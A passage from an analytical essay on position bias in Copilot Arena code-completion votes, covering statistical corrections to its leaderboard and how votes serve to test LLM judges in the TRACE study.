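| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% | 55% |
| Gemini Flash | 85% | 12.8% | 49% |

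The two models won about equally often in the top position, but Sonnet won nearly twice as often as the other model in the bottom position. Each model appeared in each position about half the time, so the average in the last column approximates its overall win rate. Sonnet leads by about 6 percentage points on that average, and more than 5 of them come from the bottom position.

Chi and colleagues called this surprising and promised further analysis, but the 2025 paper has no breakdown by model and position. It is surprising for the cascade explanation too. Suppose developers read the top completion, accept it if it is good enough, and otherwise sometimes go on to the bottom one. Let $a_S$ and $a_G$ be the chances that a developer who reads a completion from Sonnet or Gemini Flash accepts it, $a_R$ the same chance for a typical rival, and $c$ the chance that a developer who turns down the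 top completion reads the other. When Sonnet is below, its odds of winning a vote are

$$\frac{(1-a_R)\,c\,a_S}{a_R}$$

The formula for Gemini Flash's odds is the same, with $a_G$ in place of $a_S$, so dividing Sonnet's odds by Gemini Flash's leaves $a_S/a_G$. The observed odds are 0.31 for Sonnet (23.4 to 76.6) and 0.15 for Gemini Flash (12.8 to 87.2), so developers would have to accept the Sonnet completions they read about twice as often as the Gemini Flash completions they read.

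A gap that large should also be visible on top. With a weaker model above, developers turn down the top completion more often, and some of them then accept the one below. When Sonnet is on top, its odds are

$$\frac{a_S}{(1-a_S)\,c\,a_R}$$

and the advantage over Gemini Flash should be at least as large as it is below, because Sonnet gains from a higher $a_S$ in the numerator and a lower $1-a_S$ in the denominator. Given Sonnet's 86.7%, Gemini Flash should have won no more than about 76% of its votes on top. It won 85%.

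A constant bias towards the top completion doesn't fit well either, if it multiplies every model's odds by the same amount. Sonnet's odds would then be about twice Gemini Flash's in both positions, but in the top position they were only about 15% higher.

Some of this may be chance. Each model had at least 1,000 votes, so there may have been only about 500 in each position, which makes the difference between the models uncertain by about 4 or 5 percentage points either way. Sonnet's lead when its completion was shown at the bottom is too large to be chance, but its true lead when shown at the top could be anywhere from nothing to about 6 points. The team also had nine models to choose from and may have picked these two because they differed so strikingly, so a typical pair could show a much smaller contrast.

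If the pattern is real, the model mattered to developers who chose the bottom completion but hardly mattered to those who chose the top one. That could happen if people look at the bottom completion mainly when they notice something interesting in it, rather than when they dislike the top one. Vote shares don't show whether this happens, because a developer who dislikes the top completion may go back to typing without voting. When shown on top, Gemini Flash could have had far fewer accepts than Sonnet and still have won 85% of the votes cast. Checking this would require the number of accepts per displayed pair for each model in each position.

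A vote for the bottom completion is a more reliable sign of a deliberate choice than a vote for the top one, because the developer pressed less convenient keys, took longer and passed over the completion that most people accept.

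## Correcting for position in Copilot Arena votes

Copilot Arena randomises which completion goes on top, so each language model gets the better position about equally often. Two equally good models would therefore each win about half of their head-to-head votes, even if users never looked at the bottom completion.

Randomising the order doesn't make individual votes more informative, however. When a developer presses Tab without looking at the bottom completion, the random order determines which model wins. Such votes pull every model's win rate towards 50%, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

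Chance also gives some models the top position slightly more often than others. Each vote compares two of the ten models, so each model appeared in about 2,300 votes on average. A model could easily have been on top in 51% or 52% of its votes. Because top completions win 86% of votes, being on top 52% of the time instead of 50% adds about 1.4 percentage points to a model's win rate.

The true differences between the models are larger than the recorded ones, but how much larger depends on what developers do when they choose the top completion. Two simple assumptions about this behavior give very different estimates.

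### If most voters don't compare

Suppose a share $u$ of votes comes from developers who take the top completion without reading the other one, and the rest comes from developers who read both and choose on merit. This is a mixture model. Since the order is random, the developers who compare choose the top completion half the time, so

$$P(\text{top wins}) = u + \frac{1-u}{2} = \frac{1+u}{2}$$

An 86% share for the top completion gives $u = 0.72$. We saw earlier that position influenced at least 72% of votes, but the mixture makes the stronger assumption that position alone decided those votes.

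Now let $p$ be the chance that a developer who reads both completions prefers model $i$ to model $j$. Model $i$ also wins half of the unread votes, so its win rate is

$$w = \frac{u}{2} + (1-u)\,p = 0.36 + 0.28\,p$$

If 70% of careful readers prefer model $i$, it wins only 55.6% of the votes. A model that every careful reader preferred would win only 64%.

The 64% is also the share of individual votes that match what the developer would have preferred after reading both completions. It consists of the 28% of votes from developers who compared the two, plus half of the other 72%, which match by chance. Predicting each vote from the developer's true preference would therefore be right 64% of the time, compared with 86% for always guessing "top".

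A difference shrunk to 28% of its size also takes about 13 times as many votes to measure equally well. Under the mixture, an analysis that ignores position therefore measures the difference about as well with Copilot Arena's 11,604 votes as it would with 900 votes by developers who had read both completions.

### If developers take the first completion that will do

The voting times fitted better with developers who read the top completion and stop there if it is good enough. As before, let $a$ be the chance that a developer accepts a completion after reading it, and $c$ the chance that a developer who turns down the top completion reads the bottom one. For models of equal quality, the top completion's share of the votes is

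$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,c\,a} = \frac{1}{1+(1-a)\,c}$$

An 86% share means that $(1-a)c$ is about 0.16. If few completions are acceptable, $1-a$ is close to 1, so $c$ is also about 0.16. Developers who reject the top completion would then look at the other one about one time in six.

The voting rate could be low because few completions are acceptable or because developers seldom read either completion, so $a$ could be much higher than the voting rate. A higher $a$ would make little difference to the result. If $a$ were 30%, close to the acceptance rate at JetBrains, $c$ would be 0.23.

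When model $i$ is on top, it wins a vote with chance $a_i$. When it is below model $j$, the developer has to turn down $j$'s completion, look below and accept $i$'s, which has a chance of $(1-a_j)\,c\,a_i$. Adding up both orders gives

$$\frac{\text{votes for } i}{\text{votes for } j} = \frac{a_i\,[1+(1-a_j)\,c]}{a_j\,[1+(1-a_i)\,c]} \approx \frac{a_i}{a_j}$$

The two brackets are nearly equal, so a model whose completions are acceptable 1.25 times as often gets about 1.25 times as many votes, even though the top completion wins 86% of the time.

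A developer who finds the top completion good enough never learns whether the bottom one was better, so Copilot Arena votes don't measure preference in the usual sense. If two models produce acceptable code equally often, but one always writes it a little more clearly, the clearer model gains almost no advantage in the votes.

### What the leaderboard implies

Chi and colleagues estimate the Bradley–Terry strengths with a logistic regression that predicts whether the top completion wins. For each vote, they enter +1 for the model on top and −1 for the model below. They leave out the intercept, a constant that would raise the top completion's chances regardless of which models are paired. Their formula therefore gives the top completion a 50% chance of winning when the two models are equally strong, although top completions win 86% of votes.

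Including position would take one more term:

$$P(\text{top wins}) = \sigma(\gamma + \beta_{\text{top}} - \beta_{\text{bottom}})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and $\gamma$ is the advantage of being on top. An 86% share corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 1.8, which multiplies the top completion's odds by six. Including $\gamma$ would also remove the noise caused by some models happening to be on top more often than others.

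The published strengths give DeepSeek Coder, ranked first, a 55.5% chance of winning a vote against GPT-4o mini, ranked last. With the position term, this win rate requires a strength difference of about 0.45, which would give DeepSeek Coder a 61% chance if neither model had the better position. Under the mixture, about 70% of developers who read both completions would prefer DeepSeek Coder's. If developers take the first acceptable completion, DeepSeek Coder's completions are acceptable about 1.25 times as often as GPT-4o mini's.

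However, the published strengths may be on a different scale from the formula's. In their November 2024 post, Chi and colleagues gave scores in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. DeepSeek scored 1074 and GPT-4o mini 962, which gives DeepSeek a 65.6% chance of winning. A fall to 55.5% would be large for a paper that covers many of the same models. More likely, the paper's strengths are Elo points divided by 400, in which case the formula should use powers of 10 instead of $e$. DeepSeek's lead over the model Codestral was 28 points in the post and 0.07 in the paper, which is exactly 28 divided by 400, although the other models don't match as closely.

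The published error margins also suggest that the strengths are on a scale of powers of 10. With about 2,300 votes per model, each strength should be uncertain by 0.07 or 0.08 either way on the scale of the paper's formula, and by roughly the published 0.03 on a scale of powers of 10. The regression also penalises large strengths, and a heavy penalty could have shrunk both the strengths and their margins. In either case, the true win rate would be further from 50% than the formula suggests.

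| DeepSeek Coder against GPT-4o mini | Strengths as powers of $e$ | Strengths as powers of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate, ignoring position | 55.5% | 62% |
| Preference, with a position term | 61% | 73% |
| Preference, under the mixture | 70% | 94% |
| Ratio of acceptance rates, if developers take the first that will do | 1.25 | 1.66 |

Chi and colleagues published only the strengths. The other figures are calculated from those strengths and the 86% top share, assuming that this share is the same for every pair of models.

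The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth, which makes the mixture look doubtful. The mixture would then mean that 94% of developers who read both completions preferred DeepSeek Coder, with a margin of error from about 85% to an impossible 103%. In the paper's offline test of filling in missing code, DeepSeek Coder solved 59% of the problems and GPT-4o mini solved 43% with the same prompting method. The two models must often have both produced usable code or both failed, so a near-unanimous preference for one of them would be surprising.

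The corrections do not change the order of the models much. They widen all the differences between models, so DeepSeek Coder stays at the top and GPT-4o mini at the bottom. The corrections matter to someone who is deciding whether switching models is worth the cost, or who wants to learn from individual votes.

### Adjusting for length and response time

Chi and colleagues refit the leaderboard with two other features of each pair, the differences in length and response time between the completions. The coefficient for length was 0.21 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32), so developers tended to choose the longer completion. For response time it was −0.17 (−0.33 to 0.00), which suggests a small disadvantage for the slower model. This is odd, because both completions appear together and developers can't tell which one took longer. The interval reaches zero, so the effect may be due to chance.

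The adjustment hardly affected the ranking. DeepSeek Coder rose from 0.07 to 0.08, GPT-4o mini stayed at −0.15, and a few models in the middle swapped places.

It isn't clear that one should adjust for length. If developers like longer completions because they save more typing, the adjustment leaves out part of what makes a model useful. The preference also seems to depend on the task. In Copilot Arena's editing feature, where users describe the change they want, Arena found that people tended to prefer shorter responses, though it noted that response length may be correlated with model quality.

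Neither version of the leaderboard has a term for position. The extension logs which model was on top, so the team could have added one with almost no extra work.

### Testing the mixture on Sonnet and Gemini Flash

If the mixture is right, a model's win rate should be exactly $u$ higher when its completion is on top than when it is at the bottom, however good the model is. A model that careful readers prefer with probability $q$ wins $u+(1-u)q$ of its votes on top and $(1-u)q$ at the bottom, so the $q$ terms cancel in the difference.

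We can check this with the November 2024 figures for two models on Arena's site. The top completion won 82% of the votes then, so $u$ was 0.64 and every model should have a gap of about 64 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 63.3 points, but Gemini Flash's was 72.2.

Whether chance can explain the difference depends on how many votes the two models had. If each of the nine models had only the minimum of 1,000 votes, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the largest and smallest gaps more than 10% of the time. If each had the average of about 2,200 votes, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

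We can also use the same figures to count only votes for the bottom completion. Sonnet won 23.4% of the time when it was on the bottom, while its rivals won 13.3% of the time when Sonnet was on top. Sonnet therefore won about 64% of the bottom votes in its pairs, compared with 55% of all its votes. Gemini Flash won 46% of the bottom votes in its pairs and 49% of all its votes.

The mixture predicts these results quite well. From the models' overall win rates, it predicts 64% for Sonnet and 47% for Gemini Flash among bottom votes. If developers took the first acceptable completion, and few were acceptable, Sonnet should have won about 55% of the bottom votes, the same as overall. But Sonnet's pairs may have had fewer than 200 bottom votes, which would make its 64% uncertain by about 7 points either way.

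The mixture mispredicts how often people voted for the bottom completion. They chose it in 18% of votes on pairs with Sonnet and 14% of votes on pairs with Gemini Flash. The simplest fix is to let $u$ differ between pairs, using about 0.63 for pairs with Sonnet and 0.72 for pairs with Gemini Flash.

Response time could explain this difference, since developers who wait longer for a pair may be more willing to read both completions. Sonnet was the slowest of the nine models, with a median response time of 2.29 seconds, and Gemini Flash was the fastest, at 0.55 seconds. This is speculation based on two models, but the team could test it by comparing the bottom completion's share of votes in fast and slow pairs. If it is right, votes cast without reading both completions pull the win rates of fast models towards 50% more strongly than those of slow models, even with random order.

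### Keeping only votes for the bottom completion

Researchers can also try to remove unread votes instead of modelling them. When Mittal and colleagues sampled Copilot Arena votes to test automated judges, they kept only records in which the developer had accepted the second completion, because developers may accept the first without properly inspecting the second. They also dropped pairs with identical completions. Theirs seems to be the only published filter for inattentive votes on paired code completions.

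Of the paper's 11,604 votes, about 1,600 went to the bottom completion. Under the mixture, all of these come from developers who compared, and the win rate among them is the true preference $p$. Keeping only these votes discards 86% of the data, but for two closely matched models it gives a more precise estimate of $p$ than analyzing all the votes and ignoring position. Measured in careful votes, as before, the full log is worth about 900 if we ignore position, the bottom votes alone are worth 1,600, and the full log is worth about 1,900 if we model position correctly.

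The filter has a precedent in web search. Radlinski and Joachims proposed FairPairs in their 2006 paper *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*. FairPairs pairs neighbouring search results, swaps the two results in each pair with 50% probability, and counts a click on the lower result as a vote for it over the one above. They chose clicks on the lower result because eye-tracking had shown that people usually read from top to bottom and are less likely to look at the result just below the one they click than at the one just above it.

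Random swapping is essential here. Earlier methods treated a click as a preference for the clicked result over the skipped results above it, without changing the order of the results. All such preferences contradict the existing ranking, so a system trained on them can satisfy every one by reversing the ranking.

Radlinski and Joachims proved that when two results are randomly swapped, the more relevant one gets more clicks in the lower position than the other does there, under two assumptions. The first is that people's clicks depend on how relevant the results are, not on which particular documents they are. The second is that making the lower result more relevant increases its clicks by more than making the upper result more relevant does.

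They tested the second assumption over three months and 44,399 queries to a search engine for academic articles, randomly moving the fiftieth result into the top eight. When this presumably poor result was the upper one of a pair, people clicked slightly less on the result below it, apparently because some of them gave up. The assumption may sound trivial because we would expect the reverse, with a better upper result taking clicks away from the lower one. It still held, because the upper result's effect was much smaller than that of the lower result's own relevance.

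It might not hold as well in an editor. A developer who sees a bad completion on top can keep typing without voting, and the completion below then loses a vote it might have won. This hurts good models most, because the completions shown above theirs are more often bad. Testing for this effect would require knowing how often each pair of models led to no vote.

The proof also covers only which result is better, not by how much. If position multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, as in the regression with an intercept, a model with a 61% chance of beating its rival on equal terms would win 68% of the bottom votes. The filter would therefore exaggerate its lead.

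Bottom votes also come disproportionately from developers who habitually read both completions, since a developer who always presses Tab never casts one. Developers took longest over bottom votes when the two completions were similar, so these votes may include many close decisions. It is hard to check whether the ranking depends on a few careful users, because the 1,600 votes are spread over ten models, and each model has only about 325 votes and a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points either way.

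### Dropping fast votes or habitual users

Another possible filter removes votes that came too quickly for the developer to have read anything. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) kept a vote on a pair of AI-built websites only if the user had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes with them. They also removed ties and pairs whose code differed by less than 5%. The median time among the remaining 6,858 votes was 188 seconds.

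A minute is a sensible minimum for trying out two websites, but no limit is equally clear for two short pieces of code. The published medians also show that a time limit can't remove most of the position effect in Copilot Arena. Developers took a median of 6 seconds to vote for the top completion, so a 6-second minimum would remove about half of those votes. Even if it removed no votes for the bottom completion, the top would still win 75% of the remaining votes.

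Filtering out votes made below a minimum time would also remove easy decisions. If one completion is in the wrong programming language, a developer can choose the other almost immediately, and that quick vote reflects a real difference between the models. Removing such votes could make good and bad models look more alike, which is the problem the filter is meant to solve.

One could instead drop users who never choose the bottom completion. Copilot Arena gives each user an ID, so its team could do this, although it doesn't appear to have. But the average user cast only seven votes, so the rule would drop some users by chance. Someone who chooses the bottom completion 14% of the time has a 35% chance of never choosing it in seven votes. Even a developer who reads both completions and has no position bias has a one in eight chance of choosing the top one in all of their first three votes.

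For users with a single vote, the rule keeps the vote only if it went to the bottom completion, so it has the same effect as the previous filter. It makes more sense for heavy users, because a careful reader with 20 votes has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the top completion every time. Planting an obvious error in one completion would identify inattentive users more directly.

### Weighting votes by the chance of reading

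Search engine researchers usually keep all the clicks and use inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each click by the probability that the user examined that position. If people look at the fifth result a quarter as often as the first, a click on the fifth result counts four times as much as one on the first.

Joachims and colleagues published a version of this method in 2017. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes it as provably unbiased, but it requires knowing how likely users are to examine each position. Search companies can estimate this by shuffling results, which makes the results worse for users. In the published version of the same paper (2019), Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues avoid shuffling by using old logs from several ranking systems. Different systems put the same document in different places, so the logs already contain something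 close to an experiment. They tested their method on searches of academic articles and of files in Google Drive.

Copilot Arena randomises the order of every pair, so there is no need to search old logs for such an experiment. If developers always read the top completion and accept the first adequate one, each bottom vote should count about six times as much as a top vote. But random order gives every model the same mixture of positions, so the weights leave the expected ranking almost unchanged here. They also make the ranking less precise, because the relatively few bottom votes carry half the total weight. The 11,604 votes would give about as much precision as 5,600 equally weighted ones.

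Under the mixture, the weights reduce the bias but don't remove it. They correct for completions that developers didn't read, assuming that nobody accepts an unread completion. But under the mixture, the bias comes from developers accepting the top completion without comparing it with anything. A true preference of 70%, which appears as 55.6% in the raw votes, would appear as about 62% after weighting.

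Weighting is more useful when the order isn't random, for example if a tool always lists its top-ranked completion first. I know of no published analysis that applies weighting to paired completion votes.

### Getting developers to look at both

All these corrections are attempts to infer, after the vote, which completions each user read. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that gives users more to inspect before they vote. A user asks for a program and gets answers from two models, along with the results of running the code. The answers and results appear only after both programs have finished running, and users can then try out and edit the programs. They can also vote for a tie or say that both are bad, which Copilot Arena doesn't allow.

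To build their leaderboard, Zhuo and colleagues removed conversations with fewer than two turns or without any code execution. This left 4,731 votes from about 14,000 conversations. The filter makes it more likely that voters were engaged and had working programs to compare, but it doesn't establish that they looked at both. It would also be hard to apply in an editor, where a completion is often a fragment of an unfinished file and can't run.

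No published study seems to have forced developers to view both completions before accepting one. An extension could hide each completion until the developer presses a key, or show them one after the other in random order. Either method would interrupt developers' work and probably reduce the number of votes, which already falls when developers have to wait.

Copilot Arena could limit the disruption by doing this for a small random share of pairs. About 300 votes involving Sonnet, for example, would be enough to tell whether developers who have seen both completions choose Sonnet's 64% of the time or 55%.

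## Using Copilot Arena votes to test automated judges

Copilot Arena's votes can also serve as reference answers for testing automated judges, which toolmakers increasingly use to compare models. A judge is usually a language model that reads two pieces of code and picks the better one. GitHub uses one in the offline tests described in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. A judge is much cheaper than a panel of developers, but it is a good substitute only if it picks the code developers would pick.

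Mittal and colleagues test automated judges with a framework called TRACE, which treats the developer's vote as the correct answer and has judges predict it. TRACE covers 500 votes each on completions, edits and chat answers. According to the abstract, even the best judges align with human preference only 6–18% above chance, with the 18% figure coming from completions. The weak alignment could reflect poor judges or poor votes.

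### Two ways to score a judge

TRACE has 13 judges. Seven are general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and four are language models specially trained to judge. The other two are reward models, which give each completion a score.

Each language model judge receives the code before and after the cursor and both completions, then outputs A or B. It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Positionally consistent accuracy is the share of pairs where the judge agrees with the developer, counting only pairs where it picks the same completion in both orders. Overall accuracy covers all 500 pairs, and the published figures fit a rule that gives credit only when the judge picks the developer's completion both times. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the same completion twice in 408 pairs and matched the developer's choice in 278 of them, which gives a positionally consistent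 accuracy of 68.1% and an overall accuracy of 55.6%.

The two measures have different baselines. A judge that guesses at random each time is consistent on half the pairs and right on half of those, so it scores 50% on consistent cases but only 25% overall. GPT-4o's 38.6% overall is therefore better than guessing, even though it is below 50%. A reward model gives the same scores in either order, so guessing would give it 50% on both measures. This difference in baselines makes it unfair to compare Sonnet's 55.6% with the 60.8% of the best reward model, GRM-Gemma-2B.

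A fairer comparison is each judge's expected accuracy when every pair is shown once, in random order. If a judge's choice changes with the order, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so that pair counts as half correct.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Choice changed | Right when consistent | Right in a random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.6% | 18.4% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
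| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 13.6% | 62.7% | 61.0% |
| Skywork Critic | 48.6% | 23.2% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.0% | 37.6% | 65.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 28.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% |
| Prometheus 2 | 29.6% | 44.8% | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 60.8% | 0% | 60.8% | 60.8% |

The second and last columns of figures are calculated from the published figures and treat any unusable answer as a changed choice. Sonnet does better than the reward model on this measure. An appendix also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right in both orders 57.8% of the time.

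Mittal and colleagues conclude that much of the judges' error comes from sensitivity to order. That is true of the overall measure, but this sensitivity reduces Sonnet's usefulness less than the 12-point difference between its two scores suggests. If Sonnet had been as accurate on the 92 pairs where its choice changed with the order as it was on the other pairs, it would have been right 68.1% of the time instead of 64.8%.

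The problem also occurs outside TRACE. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two summaries changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges for software engineering, also found that position affects verdicts and recommends testing both orders.

### A sample of votes for the bottom completion

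Mittal and colleagues kept only votes for the second completion, so the correct answer in the original order is always B. A judge that always answered B would score 100% if TRACE tested only that order. Since TRACE requires the right answer in both orders, this judge scores zero.

The reward models lack this protection, and GRM-Gemma-2B's score looks like an artifact of the filter. Another appendix table separates prompts that fit into each model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, from prompts the software had to cut short. GRM-Gemma-2B was right on 54.6% of the completion pairs that fit and 100% of those that didn't. Given its overall score, these percentages must correspond to 236 of 432 pairs and 68 of 68.

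A model that barely beats chance on complete prompts should not get 68 in a row right on damaged ones. The cut probably removed the completions themselves, so both versions got the same score and the software gave the tie to the second completion, which is always the "right" one. This is a guess, and the paper's stated rule would give ties to the first. But the 54.6% seems a better estimate of the model's accuracy, and its margin of error of about 5 points either way includes 50%.

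The filter could also favour judges that tend to choose code from particular models. In Chi and colleagues' early data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did unusually well in the bottom position, winning about 64% of the bottom votes in its pairs. The best judge in the table, Claude Sonnet 4, is a later model from the same family and might tend to choose code in its predecessor's style. However, with ten competing models, only about a fifth of pairs would include 3.5 Sonnet. Always choosing it in those pairs and guessing in the rest would be about 3 points more accurate than guessing throughout, while Sonnet 4 is 15 points more accurate.

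### Scores with and without unread votes

If the team had sampled votes at random, the scores would have been much harder to interpret. Under the mixture model, even a judge that always picked the completion a careful developer would prefer would agree with only about 64% of votes.

That ceiling doesn't apply to this sample. Under the mixture, everyone who votes for the bottom completion has read both, so a perfect judge could reach 100%. Sonnet's 64.8% is almost exactly at the ceiling, but this doesn't show that the judge is nearly perfect and that the remaining disagreement comes from noise in the votes.

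We can also reverse the calculation to estimate what TRACE would have found without the filter, assuming that careful votes for the top completion are as predictable as votes for the bottom one. The table includes TRACE's human comparison, which is the majority opinion of three engineers.

| | Bottom votes only | All votes, under the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 64% |
| Majority of three engineers | 83% | 59% |
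| Claude Sonnet 4, random order | 65% | 54% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Without the filter, the engineers' lead over Sonnet would shrink from about 18 points to 5, and a careless reader might conclude that nobody can predict what developers prefer.

The 64% ceiling holds only if the mixture is right. If developers instead read the top completion and accept it if it is good enough, a vote for the top completion is still evidence about the code. Suppose 30% of completions are acceptable, independently of each other. In 30% of top votes, the completion below would also have been acceptable, and a judge could only guess which one the developer took. In the other 70%, a perfect judge would predict the vote correctly. The ceiling for all votes would be about 87%.

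Mittal and colleagues could test how developers read the pairs by showing their engineers a few hundred in which the developer chose the top completion. If the mixture is right, the engineers' majority should agree with only about 55% of those choices, because most were made without comparing the two completions. If developers instead take the first acceptable completion, agreement should be 73% or higher.

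### Three engineers and 30 votes

The 83% comes from 30 of the completion examples. Three engineers reviewed each one on a website that showed the surrounding code and the two options in random order. The majority's choice matched the original developer's on 25 of the 30. With so few examples, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 66% to 93%.

Even so, the result is some evidence that the filter worked. If the 64% ceiling applied to these votes, even perfect reviewers would have matched 25 or more of them only about 2% of the time. The engineers agreed with the original user on 20 of 30 examples for code edits, where the team kept votes for either option, and on 21 for chat. Noisier votes would be expected to lower agreement, but the tasks also differ, and a gap of four or five examples could easily be chance.

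The paper reports that the engineers beat the best judge by 22.5 points, taking GRM-Gemma-2B's doubtful 60.8% as the best score. Their lead over Sonnet with random ordering is 18.5 points.

That comparison still overstates the engineers' lead, because it sets three people against one judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite mistake in earlier software engineering research. Researchers compared judges with a pooled human rating, which is smoother than any one person's, but compared individual people with each other. This made the judges look better than they were. In TRACE, the engineers' predictions are pooled, which helps the humans. If the three engineers made their errors independently, each alone would have agreed with the developer about 74% of the time, about 9 points more than Sonnet.

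Some evidence suggests that humans still have a real lead over automated judges. When He and colleagues gave humans and judges comparable targets, the best judges from the original studies still scored below the human baseline overall across code summaries, commit messages and code readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges on those three tasks. Predicting which completion a developer will insert is a different task, though, and nobody seems to have repeated TRACE's completion test, whose judges date from 2025 or earlier, with these newer models.

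### Clear code and working code

To find out where judges and developers differ, Mittal and colleagues listed ten qualities of completions. GPT-4o proposed some of them after reading pairs of completions, and others came from engineers' written reasons for preferring one option. GPT-5.1 then marked which completion in each pair did better on each quality. The team used these marks to fit one regression that predicts developers' choices and a separate one for each judge's choices. A judge overweights a quality if that quality's coefficient is larger in the judge's regression than in the developers'.

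For completions, judges put too much weight on "functional and logical alignment", meaning that the code does what one would expect, and too little on "explicitness and clarity", such as writing `user_count = len(users)` instead of `uc = len(u)`. In one pair, both completions continued a method for analysing stock prices. One handled the first day inside the loop, while the other set the first day's value explicitly and started the loop on the second day. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges that gave consistent answers preferred the other.

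The paper's explanation is that judges rely on what they can verify from the code alone, whereas clarity may depend on a team's conventions. That is plausible, but noise in the votes could produce part of the result. Random votes shrink all of the developers' coefficients towards zero, so a judge with the same preferences would seem to overweight every quality that both favor. This might explain the finding on working code, but it can't explain the one on clarity, where the judges have the smaller coefficient, assuming developers and judges both favor clear code.

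The judges' instructions may also cause some disagreement. TRACE tells judges not to let response length influence them, but Chi and colleagues found that Copilot Arena's users tended to choose the longer completion. A judge that follows its instructions would predict some of those votes incorrectly.

If the judges' main problem were giving qualities the wrong weight, telling them what to look for should help. Adding all ten qualities to the prompt raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on consistent cases from 62.2% to 63.8%, and adding only the quality it misjudged most raised it to 65.3%. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at about 62% with either prompt, and the specialised judge Atla Selene 1 got slightly worse. A list of general qualities may not help a judge much without information about what the developer was about to write.

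### How much of the gap is the judges' fault

Sonnet's choice differs from the developer's on about 35 votes in 100 when it judges each pair once. The majority choice of three engineers differs on about 17, and a single engineer's perhaps on 26. Sonnet's shortcomings therefore account for between 9 and 18 of the 35 disagreements, or a quarter to a half. About 3 of those come from its sensitivity to the order of the two completions.

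The rest is disagreement that a competent outsider would also have. Some of it is presumably noise in the votes, such as a developer inserting a completion just to inspect it. Some reflects things only the developer knew, like what the next function was going to do. Those votes are still valid records of preference, even though nobody else could predict them. The engineers' 83% doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from each source. The filter removed unread votes for the top completion, the largest suspected source of noise in Copilot Arena, so they don't contribute to it.

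These shares are very uncertain. Within the engineers' margin of error, their majority would beat Sonnet by anywhere from less than 2 points to 28. Mittal and colleagues also replaced the developer's vote with the majority vote of the developer and the three engineers, and the judges' agreement remained moderate. This suggests a real weakness in the judges, but it uses the same 30 examples. Having engineers review 300 examples would reduce the uncertainty in their score to about 4 points either way.

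## Habit and attention: who accepts, and whether they read

An outsider reviewing a pair of completions can't know what the developer was doing when they appeared. The same person may study one suggestion closely and keep typing without reading the next. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar and colleagues tried to recover this information by asking the programmers.

### Labelling the gaps in the log

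The researchers gave 21 programmers from their own organisation a short task each, such as writing tests or editing an existing class, with Copilot switched on. Eleven had never used Copilot. Right afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of their session, divided into segments at every logged event, and gave each segment one of 12 labels. These included "thinking/verifying suggestion", "writing new functionality" and "prompt crafting" (writing a comment or some code to get a better suggestion). The sessions covered 1,096 suggestions.

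The labels describe what the researchers call the programmer's latent, or hidden, state. Telemetry lacks it because the editor logs events but not what the programmer does between them. Writing $\phi$ for the state, $X$ for the code so far and $S$ for the suggestion,

$$P(\text{accept} \mid X, S) = \sum_{\phi} P(\phi \mid X, S)\; P(\text{accept} \mid X, S, \phi)$$

A model trained on telemetry can learn only the left-hand side, an average over states. The programmers accepted 80% of suggestions while verifying and 7% while writing new code. A suggestion equally likely to appear in either state would be accepted about 44% of the time, which is far from the rate in either state.

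In their later paper on Copilot's telemetry, Mozannar and colleagues used the labelled sessions to test how much the programmer's state affects acceptance. They trained models to predict acceptance using data from all but one of the programmers, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was 61.9% without the state labels and 83.6% with them. They concluded that acceptance "may not simply be a property of suggestions and code context".

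I think the conclusion is right, but the jump exaggerates the effect. The programmers accepted 34% of suggestions, so predicting a rejection every time would have been right about 66% of the time, more often than the model without labels. That model probably did badly because it had so little training data. A model trained on the telemetry of 535 programmers scored an AUC of 0.73 on the same sessions. AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen accepted suggestion above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing would score 0.5, so telemetry does contain some useful information about these sessions.

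The label definitions also partly determine the acceptance rates. "Deferring thought" means accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, so the 98% acceptance rate in that state is expected. The instructions called for a typing label whenever a programmer typed during a segment, even if they had read the suggestion first. If they read a suggestion and rejected it by continuing to type, the segment would be labeled "writing new functionality". The 80% acceptance rate for "verifying" is therefore too high, because it excludes some cases where programmers read a suggestion and rejected it.

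The state just before a suggestion appears is a fairer test, since the programmer hasn't yet reacted to the suggestion.

| State | Accepted, by state while the suggestion was showing | Accepted, by state just before it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifying a suggestion | 80% | 56% |
| Waiting for a suggestion | 10% | 58% |
| Writing new functionality | 7% | 31% |
| Thinking about new code | 12% | 27% |
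| Prompt crafting | 11% | 22% |
| Editing their own code | 7% | 17% |

The published error margins imply roughly how many suggestions fell into each state, which is enough to estimate how well the labels alone predict acceptance. Guessing the more common outcome for each state during the suggestion would be right about 87% of the time. Doing the same with the state before the suggestion would be right about 70% of the time, only slightly better than always predicting a rejection. Much of the jump in accuracy therefore seems to come from labels that partly record the outcome.

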